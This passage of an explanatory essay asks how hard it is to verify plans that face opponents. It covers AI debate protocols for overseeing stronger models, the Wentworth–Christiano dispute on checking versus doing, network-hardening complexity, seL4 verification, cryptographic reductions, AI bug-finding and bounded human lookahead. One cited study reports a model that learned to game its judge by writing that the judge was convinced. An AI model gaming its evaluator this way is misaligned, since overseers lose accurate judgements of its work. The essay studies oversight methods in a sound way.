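More recent experiments have used AI debaters and other material. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) includes puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids. The judge can decide that both debaters are wrong, and in one transcript it did so with 95% confidence.

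In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model answers and a second can criticise the answer. Without criticism, the first model learned tricks such as writing that the judge was convinced. Letting the first model reply to the criticism raised a weaker judge's accuracy almost to that of a stronger judge that saw no reply.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for AI judges. Its debaters had to defend an assigned statement for three rounds and could not concede. Irving and his co-authors had wanted debaters to choose their own answers, so nobody would have to argue for a falsehood.

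### Errors that nobody can find

An honest debater can lose without making a mistake. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know an argument contains an error but neither can find it. The problem had arisen on its own in debate experiments.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Bob can quickly find out with the Miller–Rabin test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides all the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that this is false for at least one range, but to find out which, he would have to factor the number, and nobody knows how to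 do that in a reasonable time.

If Bob guesses, Alice divides the range he picked into ten smaller ones, and they repeat this for about 300 rounds, so he has almost no chance of ending up at a factor. A debater with unlimited computing power would find the factors, so this problem doesn't arise in the theorems about PSPACE.

The same thing can happen in a game. Suppose Alice claims that the second player wins Hex on a large empty board. Bob knows from Nash's proof that she is wrong. To convince a referee who judges only by the result of a game, he has to go first and beat her, but nobody knows a winning strategy for a board that large. If Alice is the better player, she may well win the game and convince the referee of her false claim.

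One response, called doubly-efficient debate, limits what the honest debater has to compute. Alice writes out her whole argument in steps a person could check, and Bob points to a wrong one, so Alice can no longer hide an error inside a claim she never spells out. The judge needs to examine only one step, but the debaters have to work through the whole argument. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, objects that the method excludes any computation without a written record of polynomial length that a person could check, and that it requires the human judge to be correct and unbiased. For a claim that White wins at chess, the written argument would usually be a strategy tree.

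### Letting the critic be unsure

In prover-estimator debate, Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. He doesn't have to find the error. Alice then picks an estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that smaller claim.

Suppose Alice's argument has ten parts, one of them is false, and neither side knows which. Bob says that the argument as a whole fails, and that each part has a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a part at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points if the part is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 points if it is false. On average she gains nothing. To do better, she would have to know more than Bob about where the error is.

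Bob could abuse this freedom by casting a little doubt on every part of a sound argument. If a claim needs all 100 of its parts to be true, a 1% doubt about each can add up to certainty that the claim fails. The protocol therefore guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument has stability *ρ* if changing the probability of each part by at most *ε* changes the probability of the conclusion by at most *ρε*. The 100-part argument has a *ρ* of 100. A dishonest Alice gains nothing from an unstable argument, because Bob's guarantee doesn't depend on stability.

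Bob's computation can be much larger than Alice's. Its bound contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts in each step. For a chess position with 35 replies, that factor alone is about 4 × 10^31, so the debaters would have to split the replies into small groups. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. The paper's first version, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem that came from the definition of stability. Three researchers found and corrected the error, and joined the paper as coauthors for the July 2026 version.

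*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a newer protocol. One expert, Alice, breaks her claim into parts and says which are true. Her opponent, Bob, may object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, she loses. If he doesn't object, he picks a part at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that part.

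Their example is a claim about 99 research papers. If most of the papers really support it, the judge will accept it. The table adds a stricter version, in which every paper has to support the claim, and shows Bob's chance of picking a wrong part if Alice is lying:

| What Alice says | Papers she must be lying about | Bob's chance in one round | After three such rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 support it, and a majority is enough | At least 17 of the 66 | About 1 in 4 | About 1 in 59 |
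| 50 support it, and a majority is enough | At least 1 of the 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| All 99 support it, and all must | At least 1 of the 99 | 1 in 99 | 1 in 970,299 |

The sensitivity of each step is the number after "1 in", and it means the same as *ρ* in the earlier protocol. If every step has a sensitivity of at most *ρ* and the debate has *d* levels, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. Repeating the debate somewhat more than *ρ*^*d* times makes it almost certain that he catches it. He never has to work out which part is false. The guarantee holds for every question, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does.

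Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can work with substantially fewer than *ρ*^*d* judgements on such an argument if the judge is a black box, meaning the debaters can ask for her verdicts but can't see how she reaches them.

### What the debaters still have to search

Applied to a game tree, this result gives the number of final positions in White's strategy tree. For example, Alice might claim that White can force mate within eight turns. On White's turns she names one winning move, and Bob has to challenge that move, so the sensitivity is 1. On Black's turns she claims that all 35 replies lose, and a single exception would refute her, so the sensitivity is 35. Multiplying the sensitivities over the eight turns gives 35⁴ = 1,500,625.

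If Alice's strategy has only one flaw and Bob picks replies at random, he has one chance in 1,500,625 of reaching it. The new protocols help with arguments in which many pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. A claim that White wins doesn't have this kind of overlapping support, because it is true only if every Black reply fails.

The lower bound applies when someone has to judge the final positions one at a time. If written rules determine who has won, the debaters can inspect those rules, and a single prover can use the polynomial method instead, though the prover must then work through the entire tree.

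Bob doesn't have to pick at random. A strong chess player can often tell which reply will cause trouble, and the programs that Plaat and his co-authors tested usually tried a good enough move first. A debater with this skill can win an argument after relatively little search, but he can't be certain he has picked the right side. Unless she has a short proof like those for Nim and Bridg-It, Alice has to search at least 1,500,625 final positions to be certain before the debate starts that White wins, while the referee still looks at only one.

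## Is checking a security plan this kind of problem?

The claim that a piece of software is secure has the same form as the claim that a policy wins at chess. The program is fixed, and the claim covers everything an attacker might do to it:

*For every* sequence of inputs an attacker can send, the program does nothing forbidden.

Someone first has to define "forbidden", for example as crashing or revealing a password. Even then, there are usually too many inputs to try. A program that reads one 100-byte message can receive about 7 × 10^240 different messages.

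Testers often measure how much of a program's code their tests have run, but this can mislead them. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a short program that takes two whole numbers, *x* and *y*. It divides *x* by *y* if *x* is smaller, and *y* by *x* otherwise. Testing it on (4, 2) and (8, 16) runs every line without error, but the program still fails on (0, −1) and (−1, 0) because it divides by zero.

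Security plans come in the same three forms as plans in games. Released software is a policy. A handbook that tells staff how to respond to every event is a strategy tree. A decision to protect certain parts of a network, with later responses left open, is a single move. As in a game, one successful attack refutes the software or the handbook, but not the decision about what to protect.

### Wentworth and Christiano on finding flaws

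In 2022 two AI safety researchers, John Wentworth and Paul Christiano, argued about whether checking is generally easier than doing. Wentworth thought that people who believe it is easier have been misled by problems in NP, whose answers are by definition easy to check. His counterexample was writing a program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but no method can decide for every program whether it stops.

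Christiano replied that this matters little to someone who delegates work. If a customer can't tell whether a program stops, she can send it back and ask for a clearer one. He compared this to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches takes very precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller pile. He also pointed out that reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one.

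Wentworth answered that checking becomes hard when there is an opponent, because the checker then has to cover every input. An opponent can also look for work that will fool the checker into accepting it. Wentworth thinks that reviewing papers is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake, and that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure.

Christiano agreed that verifying arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software. He attributed this almost entirely to the fact that the attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to look everywhere. But someone else can search for flaws, and a flaw is usually easy to confirm once found. He asked for an example of a flaw that would be really hard to confirm even after it was pointed out.

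Wentworth thought the lack of examples was weak evidence, since people would mostly fail to notice such flaws and would struggle to confirm any they were shown. Christiano replied that flaws that are hard but possible to confirm also count, and that one could look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm. In software, a person who claims to have found a flaw can also demonstrate it by attacking the system, even if nobody can follow her reasoning. Christiano had looked at entries in a contest for innocent-looking programs with hidden misbehaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone explained it.

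Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate the claim that an attack works from the claim that no attack works. The first needs only one example, and the attack itself is the certificate. Christiano's arguments about confirming and demonstrating flaws support the view that this claim is easy to check. To establish the second, a checker has to rule out every possible attack, and Wentworth's argument about opponents supports the view that this is hard. Another participant in the discussion noted that finding and fixing one flaw after another never establishes that none are left.

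KataGo's trouble with ring-shaped groups is consistent with both views, since it was hard to find but took only one game to demonstrate.

Christiano suggests sending doubtful work back, which gives the developer a reason to produce something that is easy to check. This doesn't help if a flawed program looks clear, and the customer may have to do without a program if every version is doubtful. His point about demonstrating an attack is strongest for software, because people can copy a program and attack the copy safely, but they can't test a plan this way if it can be tried only once.

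Critics can be machines as well as people. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI researcher Jan Leike says that humans would struggle to evaluate a large code base written by a language model, but that a second model could point out possible bugs for them to judge.

### Hardening a network

Some security plans are small enough to check by trying every attack. Suppose ten pipes carry water from a reservoir to a town. The defender can harden two of them, and an attacker who sees her choice then cuts three of the other eight. She wants a certain amount of water to reach the town whatever he does. For any set of cuts, a standard algorithm quickly calculates the most water that can still reach the town.

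She has 45 ways to choose two pipes out of ten, and he has 56 ways to choose three out of eight:

| What the checker receives | What remains to be shown | Flow calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | There is a pair of pipes to harden such that for every attack enough water gets through | Up to 2,520 |
| The two pipes to harden | For every attack, enough water gets through | Up to 56 |
| The two pipes and an attack said to defeat the plan | This attack leaves too little water | 1 |

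Finding the plan with the best worst case by trying everything takes all 2,520 calculations, but a planner often needs fewer. If cutting three particular pipes leaves too little water, that attack defeats every plan that hardens none of them, which is 21 of the 45. Counterexample-guided search uses each successful attack to rule out many plans.

Both numbers grow quickly with the size of the network, mainly because the budgets grow too. With 100 pipes, 20 to harden and 30 to cut, there are about 5 × 10^20 plans and 9 × 10^21 attacks on each. If the defender could still harden only two pipes and the attacker could cut only three, a 100-pipe network would allow 152,096 attacks on each plan, which a computer can easily check.

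Boggio Tomasaz, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the completeness of several fortification-interdiction games in the Polynomial Hierarchy*, study this problem for networks of any size. The defender hardens links, the attacker cuts links, and the defender then sends the flow. This last turn can be calculated quickly, so only two quantifiers remain. They prove that deciding whether a good enough plan exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, even if every link costs the same to harden or cut. They prove the same for a model of defending an electricity grid.

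Their proof builds a network out of a group of people, some of whom are friends. Each friendship sends one unit of flow through either of the two friends, and each person has one link to the destination. An attacker who can cut four links does the most damage by cutting off four people who are all friends with one another, which blocks the flow from all six friendships among them. Any other four cuts block at most five. The paper's example has seven friendships, so the flow falls from seven units to one.

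To keep the flow at two or more, the defender must harden links so that every group of four mutual friends includes someone whose link is safe. Checking her plan means looking for a group with no safe link, which is the same search as in Fortnow's example of 300 Facebook users.

In an interdiction problem, an attacker disrupts someone else's network. When nothing in the network is hardened, deciding whether the attacker can push the flow below a given level is usually NP-complete, since a proposed attack is easy to check. Checking a hardening plan means deciding whether it rules out every such attack, so it is coNP-complete, like checking a policy in a game of limited length.

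The problem gets harder if the defender's last move is itself difficult to work out. *Complexity of the Multilevel Critical Node Problem* (2020) considers a defender who vaccinates some points of a network, an attacker who infects others, and a defender who then protects further points to stop the spread. The problem is to decide whether there is a vaccination such that, for every infection, some protection saves enough points. It is complete for the third level of the polynomial hierarchy. A checker who is told whom to vaccinate still faces two quantifiers, "for every infection" and "there is a protection", because the plan covers only the defender's first move.

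For a long time, researchers proved such results one problem at a time. *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems* (2023) found only a handful of publications with such results for two-sided optimisation. Christoph Grüne, Lasse Wulf and their coauthors have since developed a framework that covers whole families of problems at once. *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy and PSPACE for many natural problems* starts from 26 classical NP-complete problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, and lets an opponent block parts of the solution in advance. The resulting problem is complete for the second level in every case, and each further round of protecting and blocking adds a level, as extra turns did in the paper's Hamiltonian cycle game.

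Planners often translate an NP-complete problem into an integer program, a list of linear conditions on whole numbers, and give it to a standard solver. As Grüne, Orlin and Wulf (2026) explain in *Linear Objective Problems*, if a problem complete for the second level had a translation that was both short and quick to compute, it would be in NP, and the hierarchy would collapse. Exact methods therefore tend to need exponentially large formulations. The paper applies this to planning under uncertain costs, but the argument holds for any problem complete for the second level.

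A water company with only ten main pipes can still go through all 2,520 combinations in moments.

### Building software that can be proved correct

A developer can avoid some of these searches by choosing a design that is easy to check. Many websites, for example, don't let visitors post raw HTML, the language of web pages, because it can be hard to confirm that a particular piece is harmless. They accept a simpler notation instead, which gives visitors far fewer ways to cause trouble.

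The operating-system kernel seL4 takes this approach much further. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls everything else, so a single flaw in it can undermine the whole computer. Klein and colleagues wrote theirs from scratch and kept it to 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. They also designed it to make the proof simpler. For instance, while running, the kernel handles interruptions only at a few chosen points, so the proof has to cover far fewer orders of events.

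They then proved that the C code always behaves as a written specification requires. They did this by showing that whenever the code and the specification are in matching states, any step by the code has a counterpart in the specification that leaves them in matching states again. The proof relies on about 80 invariants, such as the rule that every object in use has a record of who may access it.

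The proof models the attacker as a user program that can make any change to the parts of memory it is allowed to touch. The proof therefore covers every user program, "benign, buggy, or malicious", without listing them.

Designing, writing and testing the seL4 kernel took about two and a half person-years. Proving it correct took about 20, or eight times as much work. Nine of those 20 went into tools and libraries that others could reuse, and the team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take about six. The proof and its libraries came to 200,000 lines. But a computer checks the finished proof, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* calls this checking "an easy problem for computers".

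The team found 160 bugs while proving that the C code matched the more detailed of their two specifications. Testing, early use and automatic analysis had caught only 16 of them. Many of the bugs were simple mistakes such as typing errors, but they could still have crashed the kernel or made it insecure.

Small changes to the kernel can require a lot of new proof work. One new feature altered less than 5% of the code but broke important invariants, and the team spent about a person-year repairing the proof. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) gives this as one reason why few developers use formal methods. Another reason it gives is scale, citing a study of seL4 and other large proofs in which proof length seems to grow with the square of the length of the statement proved. If that pattern continued, a statement ten times as long would need a proof a hundred times as long.

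The theorem's "for every" covers only what the mathematical model includes. According to seL4, the proof assumes that the hardware works as the model predicts, that about 340 lines of assembly code (on one type of processor) are correct, and that about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a proper state. It also assumes that no device overwrites the kernel's memory directly. A separate proof that secrets don't leak doesn't cover timing, so someone might still learn a secret from how long an operation takes. The original proof also assumed that the compiler translated the C code into machine code correctly, but on some processors an automatic tool now verifies the translation.

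Klein and his coauthors don't claim that the kernel is secure for every purpose, because "secure" would need a separate definition for each use. They say the proof leaves an attacker only the assumptions and the specification to search for weaknesses.

seL4's *Fact Sheet* reports no violations of a verified property since 2009, and the proofs have grown to 1.3 million lines. These are the project's own figures, but independent tests of another verified program point the same way. The seL4 website quotes researchers who spent about six years of processor time looking for cases in which CompCert, a verified C compiler, produced wrong code. As of early 2011 it was the only compiler they had tested in which they found none.

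### Covering every attacker with one assumption

Cryptographers want to show a broader "for every" claim, that every method of breaking a code will fail, including methods nobody has thought of. They use reductions, which turn any successful attack into a way to solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard.

Michael Rabin published an early example in 1979. His system uses a public number *N*, the product of two secret primes. The sender squares her message and transmits the remainder after dividing by *N*. To read the message, an eavesdropper has to find a square root modulo *N*.

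Suppose someone claims to have a program that finds such square roots. With *N* = 77, we can use it to find the secret primes:

1. Pick a random number, say 10. Its square is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23.
2. Ask the program for a square root of 23 modulo 77. There are four: 10, 32, 45 and 67. The program can't tell which one we started from.
3. If it answers 45, subtract 10 to get 35. The largest common factor of 35 and 77 is 7, one of the secret primes. The answer 32 works in the same way and reveals 11.
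4. If it answers 10 or 67, we learn nothing and start again with a new random number.

Each attempt succeeds half the time, so it takes two attempts on average. The argument doesn't depend on how the program works, so it applies to any program. If no efficient method can factor *N*, then none can find the square roots.

This argument works even at a fixed size, while many results about games and networks apply only as the problem grows. If a program could find square roots modulo a particular 600-digit *N* in an hour, we could factor *N* in about two hours.

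The reduction replaces one unproven "for every" claim with another, that every factoring method is slow. The new claim is easier to trust because mathematicians have long worked on factoring, and many systems can rely on the same assumption. But it is false if P equals NP, and Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could factor quickly.

As with seL4, the proof covers only attackers who fit the model. Rabin's attacker sees *N* and the encryption of a randomly chosen message, and has to recover that message. The proof doesn't apply if he can guess the message from a short list and test each guess, if he can get the owner of the primes to compute square roots for him, or if someone steals the primes.

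### What AI changes about the search for flaws

Most software has no proof of correctness, so its developers have to look for flaws. Heiser (2026) cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines of code, and notes that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines. By that rule, a system of 20 million lines would have 20,000 to 60,000 bugs, though only some would be useful to an attacker.

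AI has made the search cheaper. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for programs that find and repair flaws without human help. The finalists' programs found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws, and the average cost was about $152 per task. In the same month, Google reported that its Big Sleep system had found 20 flaws in widely used open-source software. The system reproduced each flaw itself, and a human expert reviewed the reports before Google sent them to the developers. Newer systems are more capable, so these figures probably understate what is possible now.

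Attackers can use the same kind of tools. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in May 2025 that the time between a flaw's announcement and its first use in an attack had shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. A defender who finds a flaw still has to write a fix and get every user to install it, because an attacker needs only one user who hasn't.

Whether easier searching helps the defender more than the attacker depends partly on how similar their tools are. Suppose a program has 1,000 exploitable flaws, and the defender finds and repairs 90% of them before release, leaving 100. If the attacker's tool has different blind spots and also finds 90% of the flaws present, it finds 90 of those 100. If the attacker uses the same tool as the defender, he finds almost none of them, although all 100 are still there.

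Security reports sent to curl, a small open-source project whose software runs on billions of devices, complicate Christiano's view that flaws are easy to confirm. In July 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that only about 5% of that year's reports had described a real vulnerability, and that many of the others were plausible-sounding text from AI systems. A true report may be easy to confirm, but volunteers had to spend time dismissing the false ones. A few months later, a researcher using better AI tools sent the project a long list of possible bugs, which led to about 50 fixes. Asking for a working demonstration with each report would filter out many of the false ones.

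AI could also make proofs easier to produce. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) shows two language models failing to prove a typical theorem from seL4. The models identified its source but misused one of the project's specialised proof commands. The paper's system uses a specially trained model to suggest many possible steps, repairs faulty ones with fixed rules, and continues from the most promising. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) also applies language models to seL4's proofs and describes the results as promising.

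A small, separate program can check every step of such a proof, so nobody has to trust the model that writes it. A person still has to decide whether the theorem is the right one to prove. For seL4, that meant reading a specification of about 4,900 lines.

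## Do real plans that face other people or organisations inherit the hardness?

A ferry company wants to cut its fares to win passengers from the only other company on its route. The rival may match the cut, undercut it, add sailings or do nothing, and the first company must then respond. The claim that the cut will pay off has the same form as the claim that a chess move wins. For every reply the rival could make, the company must have a next step that leaves it better off, whatever the rival does after that, and so on. Diplomats who propose a treaty and generals who move an army also have to consider replies.

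The decision to cut fares this spring is a single move. A binder of instructions for managers to follow after each of a rival's replies is a strategy tree, and a standing rule such as "always charge one pound less than the rival" is a policy. But a plan in one of these forms can still be easy to check, as in Nim with two equal heaps.

### Playing against chance

Real plans also face weather, breakdowns and changes in demand. Papadimitriou (1983; full version, *Games against nature*, 1985) studied games against an opponent who moves at random. He proved that deciding whether a player can win such a game with at least a given probability is PSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether a player can force a win in Hex or Othello.

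Suppose a coin toss chooses *y* in the formula game from earlier. If White starts with *x* = 0, she wins when *y* is 1 and loses when it is 0, so she wins half the time. If she starts with *x* = 1, she always wins. Against an opponent who chooses *y*, *x* = 0 loses. Chance replaces "for every" with an average, but the searcher still has to work out what happens after each reply. The search may even be larger, because one bad reply no longer rules out a move.

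Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk (2013), in *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains*, compare checking a plan with finding one when outcomes are uncertain. Their example is building a sandcastle. Digging a moat works half the time. An attempt to build the castle succeeds half the time if there is a moat and a quarter of the time if there isn't. The plan "dig, dig, build" therefore succeeds with probability

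¾ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ = 0.4375.

A plan with branches does slightly better. It digs up to three times, stopping once there is a moat, and then builds the castle. This plan succeeds with probability 0.46875. A plan with a loop can keep trying until the castle stands.

With dozens of facts to track instead of two, there are too many possible histories to add up one by one:

| Form of the plan | Does this plan succeed often enough? | Is there a short plan that does? |
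|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| Branches but no loops | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| Loops | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

PP contains problems that involve deciding whether most of a huge number of cases come out as "yes". NP^PP adds the task of guessing a plan first. For plans with loops, checking a plan is in the same complexity class as finding one, as it is for short policies in generalised chess.

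In practice, a checker with a good simulator can run a plan 1,000 times and count the successes. The share of runs that succeed will usually be within about three percentage points of the plan's true probability of success, however many histories are possible. Checking is hard only when the true probability is extremely close to the required one.

Random runs are far less useful against an opponent who looks for weaknesses. If one of the 1,500,625 lines in an eight-turn strategy tree loses, 1,000 random games have only about a 1 in 1,500 chance of including it. So a plan is usually easier to check against chance events such as the weather than against an enemy, even though finding the best plan can be PSPACE-hard in both cases.

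### Hidden facts and missing replies

A planner often can't see what the other side has done. Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, compares how hard it is to decide whether any plan is certain to succeed:

| What the planner faces | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Known start and predictable outcomes | PSPACE-complete |
| Uncertain outcomes, but everything visible | EXPTIME-complete |
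| Uncertain start or outcomes, and nothing visible | Complete for exponential memory |
| Uncertain outcomes, and only some facts visible | Complete for doubly exponential time |

If a plan has to succeed whatever happens, it needs a branch for every possible outcome of an uncertain event, just as it does for every move an opponent could make. Hidden facts add another exponential, because the planner has to track which combinations of facts might be true. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations, and the set of combinations the planner can't rule out could be any of about 10^308.

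All these results assume that the planner knows what could happen. A chess program can generate every legal reply from the rules, but the ferry company has only the replies its managers thought of. The rival might do something they missed, such as leasing the best berths in the harbour or complaining to the competition authority. In war, each side works hard to prepare replies that the other hasn't imagined, and keeps them secret.

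A faster computer can search more of a game tree, but it can't find a reply that the tree leaves out. If the tree is incomplete, the checker may learn more by asking a former employee of the rival than by searching more of it.

### Typical cases and shared interests

Theorems about PSPACE describe worst cases, and most business decisions may be nothing like them. *An Improved Exponential-Time Approximation Algorithm for Fully-Alternating Games Against Nature* (2020) notes that PSPACE-completeness doesn't rule out useful algorithms for such games, although the one it presents still takes exponential time.

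Counting the possible lines of play makes more sense for the ferry company. Suppose it reviews its fares every quarter for a year, with three options each time, and the rival has four possible replies to each. A spreadsheet can handle both the full game tree, which has 20,736 lines, and a strategy tree, which has 256.

These numbers are small because the managers have treated similar replies as one. If they count every fare cut between 5% and 10% as the same reply, they may miss that a 9% cut would push the company's income below the level its bank requires. The objection about typical cases is a good one, but somebody has to check that the grouping doesn't hide a reply like this.

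Most interactions also aren't zero-sum: one side's gain isn't always the other's loss. Suppose the ferry company is new to the route. If the established company starts a fare war, both lose £1 million. If it accepts the newcomer, the newcomer earns £2 million and the established company earns £4 million. Entering the market fails in the worst case, but starting a fare war would leave the established company £5 million worse off than accepting the newcomer. A checker who knows these figures might rule out the fare war.

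She has to know what the rival wants, though. A company with ten other routes might accept the loss to frighten off newcomers elsewhere. If the two sides want the same thing and can agree on what to do, as in a helpmate, one line of play is enough. But if allies see different things and can't communicate, finding their best joint plan can be complete for NEXP, a class that contains all of EXPTIME.

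### How far ahead people look

A checker who assumes an opponent will reply perfectly may be too cautious, because people rarely find perfect replies. *Experience and insight in the Race game* (Gneezy, Rustichini and Vostroknutov, 2010) studies a game in which a marker starts on 1 and two players take turns moving it forward by one, two or three places. Whoever reaches 15 wins, and a player who lands on 3, 7 or 11 can always win from there.

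The 72 players made most of their mistakes early in the game. When they could have moved to 3, they failed to do so 33% of the time, compared with 21% for 7 and 5% for 11.

If these mistakes were independent, an expert who moved second would have beaten such players about half the time, even though the second player always loses to a perfect opponent. A plan that has a refutation can therefore work quite often against ordinary people.

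*Essays in Forward Looking Behavior in Strategic Interactions* (Mantovani, 2012) reports similar results from three very different experiments, in which most people looked two to four steps ahead. In one of them, a race game with a small prize partway through, most players worked out how to win the small prize before they worked out how to win the main one.

Large prizes don't seem to solve the problem. Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues (2022), in *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction*, studied more than 40 years of *The Price Is Right*, an American game show in which contestants take turns at a wheel and decide whether to spin again. Many seemed to consider only how to beat the next contestant, even when another would play after that.

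In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong give an average of 1.5 steps for many games. These are steps of reasoning about other people's reasoning, not turns that people look ahead. In the model, a person who takes no steps chooses at random, a person who takes one step responds to random players, and a person who takes two responds to a mixture of the first two types.

Some of these limits disappear with practice. The race-game players learned to work backwards from the end, and the game-show contestants improved over the decades. *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (Johnson, Camerer and colleagues, 2002) recorded which information people looked up while bargaining, and found that they mostly didn't reason back from the final round. Trained people quickly learned to do so. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues,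 2023) found that players of a complex board game planned further ahead as they became more expert. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, a model of experienced four-in-a-row players searches about five moves deep.

A checker should therefore be careful about using these numbers to shorten her search. An opponent may play a strong reply by luck. He may overlook a danger at first and deal with it once it is close, which is when the race-game players were most accurate. A government or large company can also give a team of specialists months to find a reply, while the people in these experiments worked alone.

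### How far ahead it pays to look

Searching far ahead may also waste effort if the future is too unpredictable. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman compare long-term strategy to weather forecasting. Sophisticated models beat simple ones by a wide margin over a few days, but their advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer. They expect the same in business and politics, where many people interact in unpredictable ways.

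They imagine two ways of using AI to run a company. An "AI advisor" suggests a decision, such as selling a product at a loss, and explains how it would improve something people can measure, such as market share. An "AI CEO" follows a long-term strategy that has no short explanation. They compare such a strategy to a queen sacrifice in chess that only an exponentially large game tree can justify. They see little evidence that these strategies would work well in the real world, and doubt that company boards would trust them blindly.

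An opponent's unpredictability can make a plan easier to reject. Suppose the ferry company predicts its rival's replies correctly 80% of the time. A plan that needs four correct predictions in a row works about 41% of the time, and one that needs ten works about 11%. The board can turn down the second plan without examining its game tree. A strategy tree with a good answer to every reply doesn't depend on such predictions, but it is much larger.

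However, some decisions still matter after the details have become unpredictable. Nobody can forecast the fifth year of a war, but the decision to start it will probably still have consequences then. Unpredictability is a reason to ignore the distant effects of choosing one fare over another, but not those of permanently losing a ship.

Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish army tests in which future heads of large companies scored lower on average than future doctors (6.7 against 7.4). They argue that the ability to process information matters less for long-term decisions than for medicine. This is weak evidence about strategy, because boards may choose leaders for many other qualities.

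One reader of Barak's blog pointed out that an AI needs to find only one long-term strategy with a large advantage, while the essay's argument requires that none exist. Another objected to treating science and engineering as short-term work. Richard Hamilton's programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, wasn't obviously useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. The same reader thought that many companies plan only as far as the next quarter, and many politicians only as far as the next election.

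The first objection seems stronger. Barak and Edelman give good reasons to expect most elaborate strategies to fail, but they don't rule out an exception, and they say their claims aren't proven.

### Revising the plan and leaving a margin

Planners rarely have to write out a whole strategy in advance. A commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue about asking an AI for plans, notes that a full plan for beating a grandmaster would be too large to provide. The AI could more practically suggest an opening pawn move, and the user could ask for another plan after seeing the resulting position. Over eight turns, the planner then supplies four moves instead of a tree with about 1.5 million lines.

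But the checker still has to judge each bare move. If the first move lets the opponent force a win, a better plan afterwards won't help. Revision works best when a step can be undone. The ferry company can lower its fares for a month, see what the rival does and restore them if the result is bad.

A company can also keep a reserve that it refills after each exchange. Suppose a rival can never cost the company more than £300,000 in a quarter, and the company can always raise that much before the next quarter by cancelling sailings. If it starts with £300,000 in the bank, it can survive for any number of quarters. Having at least £300,000 at the start of each quarter is an invariant, like the XOR of zero in Nim, so the checker has to examine only one quarter.

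A wide margin has a similar effect. If the fare cut will bring in £2 million and no reply can cost more than £500,000, the cut is worth making whatever the rival does. The £500,000 limit is hard to justify, though, because it has to cover replies that nobody listed. Without such a limit, a large margin may still not be enough, as Shin Jin-seo's two-stone start wasn't in the game he lost to KataGo.

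### Plans that leave less to check

A planner can choose moves that leave few replies, like a series of checks in chess. If each move leaves two replies, a strategy tree for eight turns has 16 lines instead of 1,500,625. A negotiator can try the same by offering a contract that the other side must sign or refuse by Friday. This is less reliable than a check in chess because the other side can ignore the deadline or make a counter-offer.

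Commitments can also shorten the list of replies a checker has to consider. Suppose a supplier could gain £1 million by abandoning a contract but would have to pay a £2 million penalty. A checker who trusts the courts to enforce the penalty can usually cross abandonment off the list.

Planners can bind themselves as well. If the ferry company contracts with its passengers to match any lower fare, it turns its plan into a policy. One line of events is then enough to refute the plan. The promise may also discourage the rival from undercutting, since lower fares would win it few passengers. But the company loses some flexibility and may have to match a fare so low that it goes bankrupt.

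Sometimes the rules allow a stronger guarantee because the planner has a dominant strategy, meaning one that does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other players do. The planner then doesn't need to predict their choices.

### One argument for every rival bid

In a second-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The economist William Vickrey showed in 1961 that bidding exactly what the item is worth to you is a dominant strategy.

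Suppose a painting is worth £100 to Alice. The only thing about her rivals that affects her is their highest bid:

| Highest rival bid | Alice's gain if she bids £80 | If she bids £100 | If she bids £120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £70 | £30 | £30 | £30 |
| £90 | 0 | £10 | £10 |
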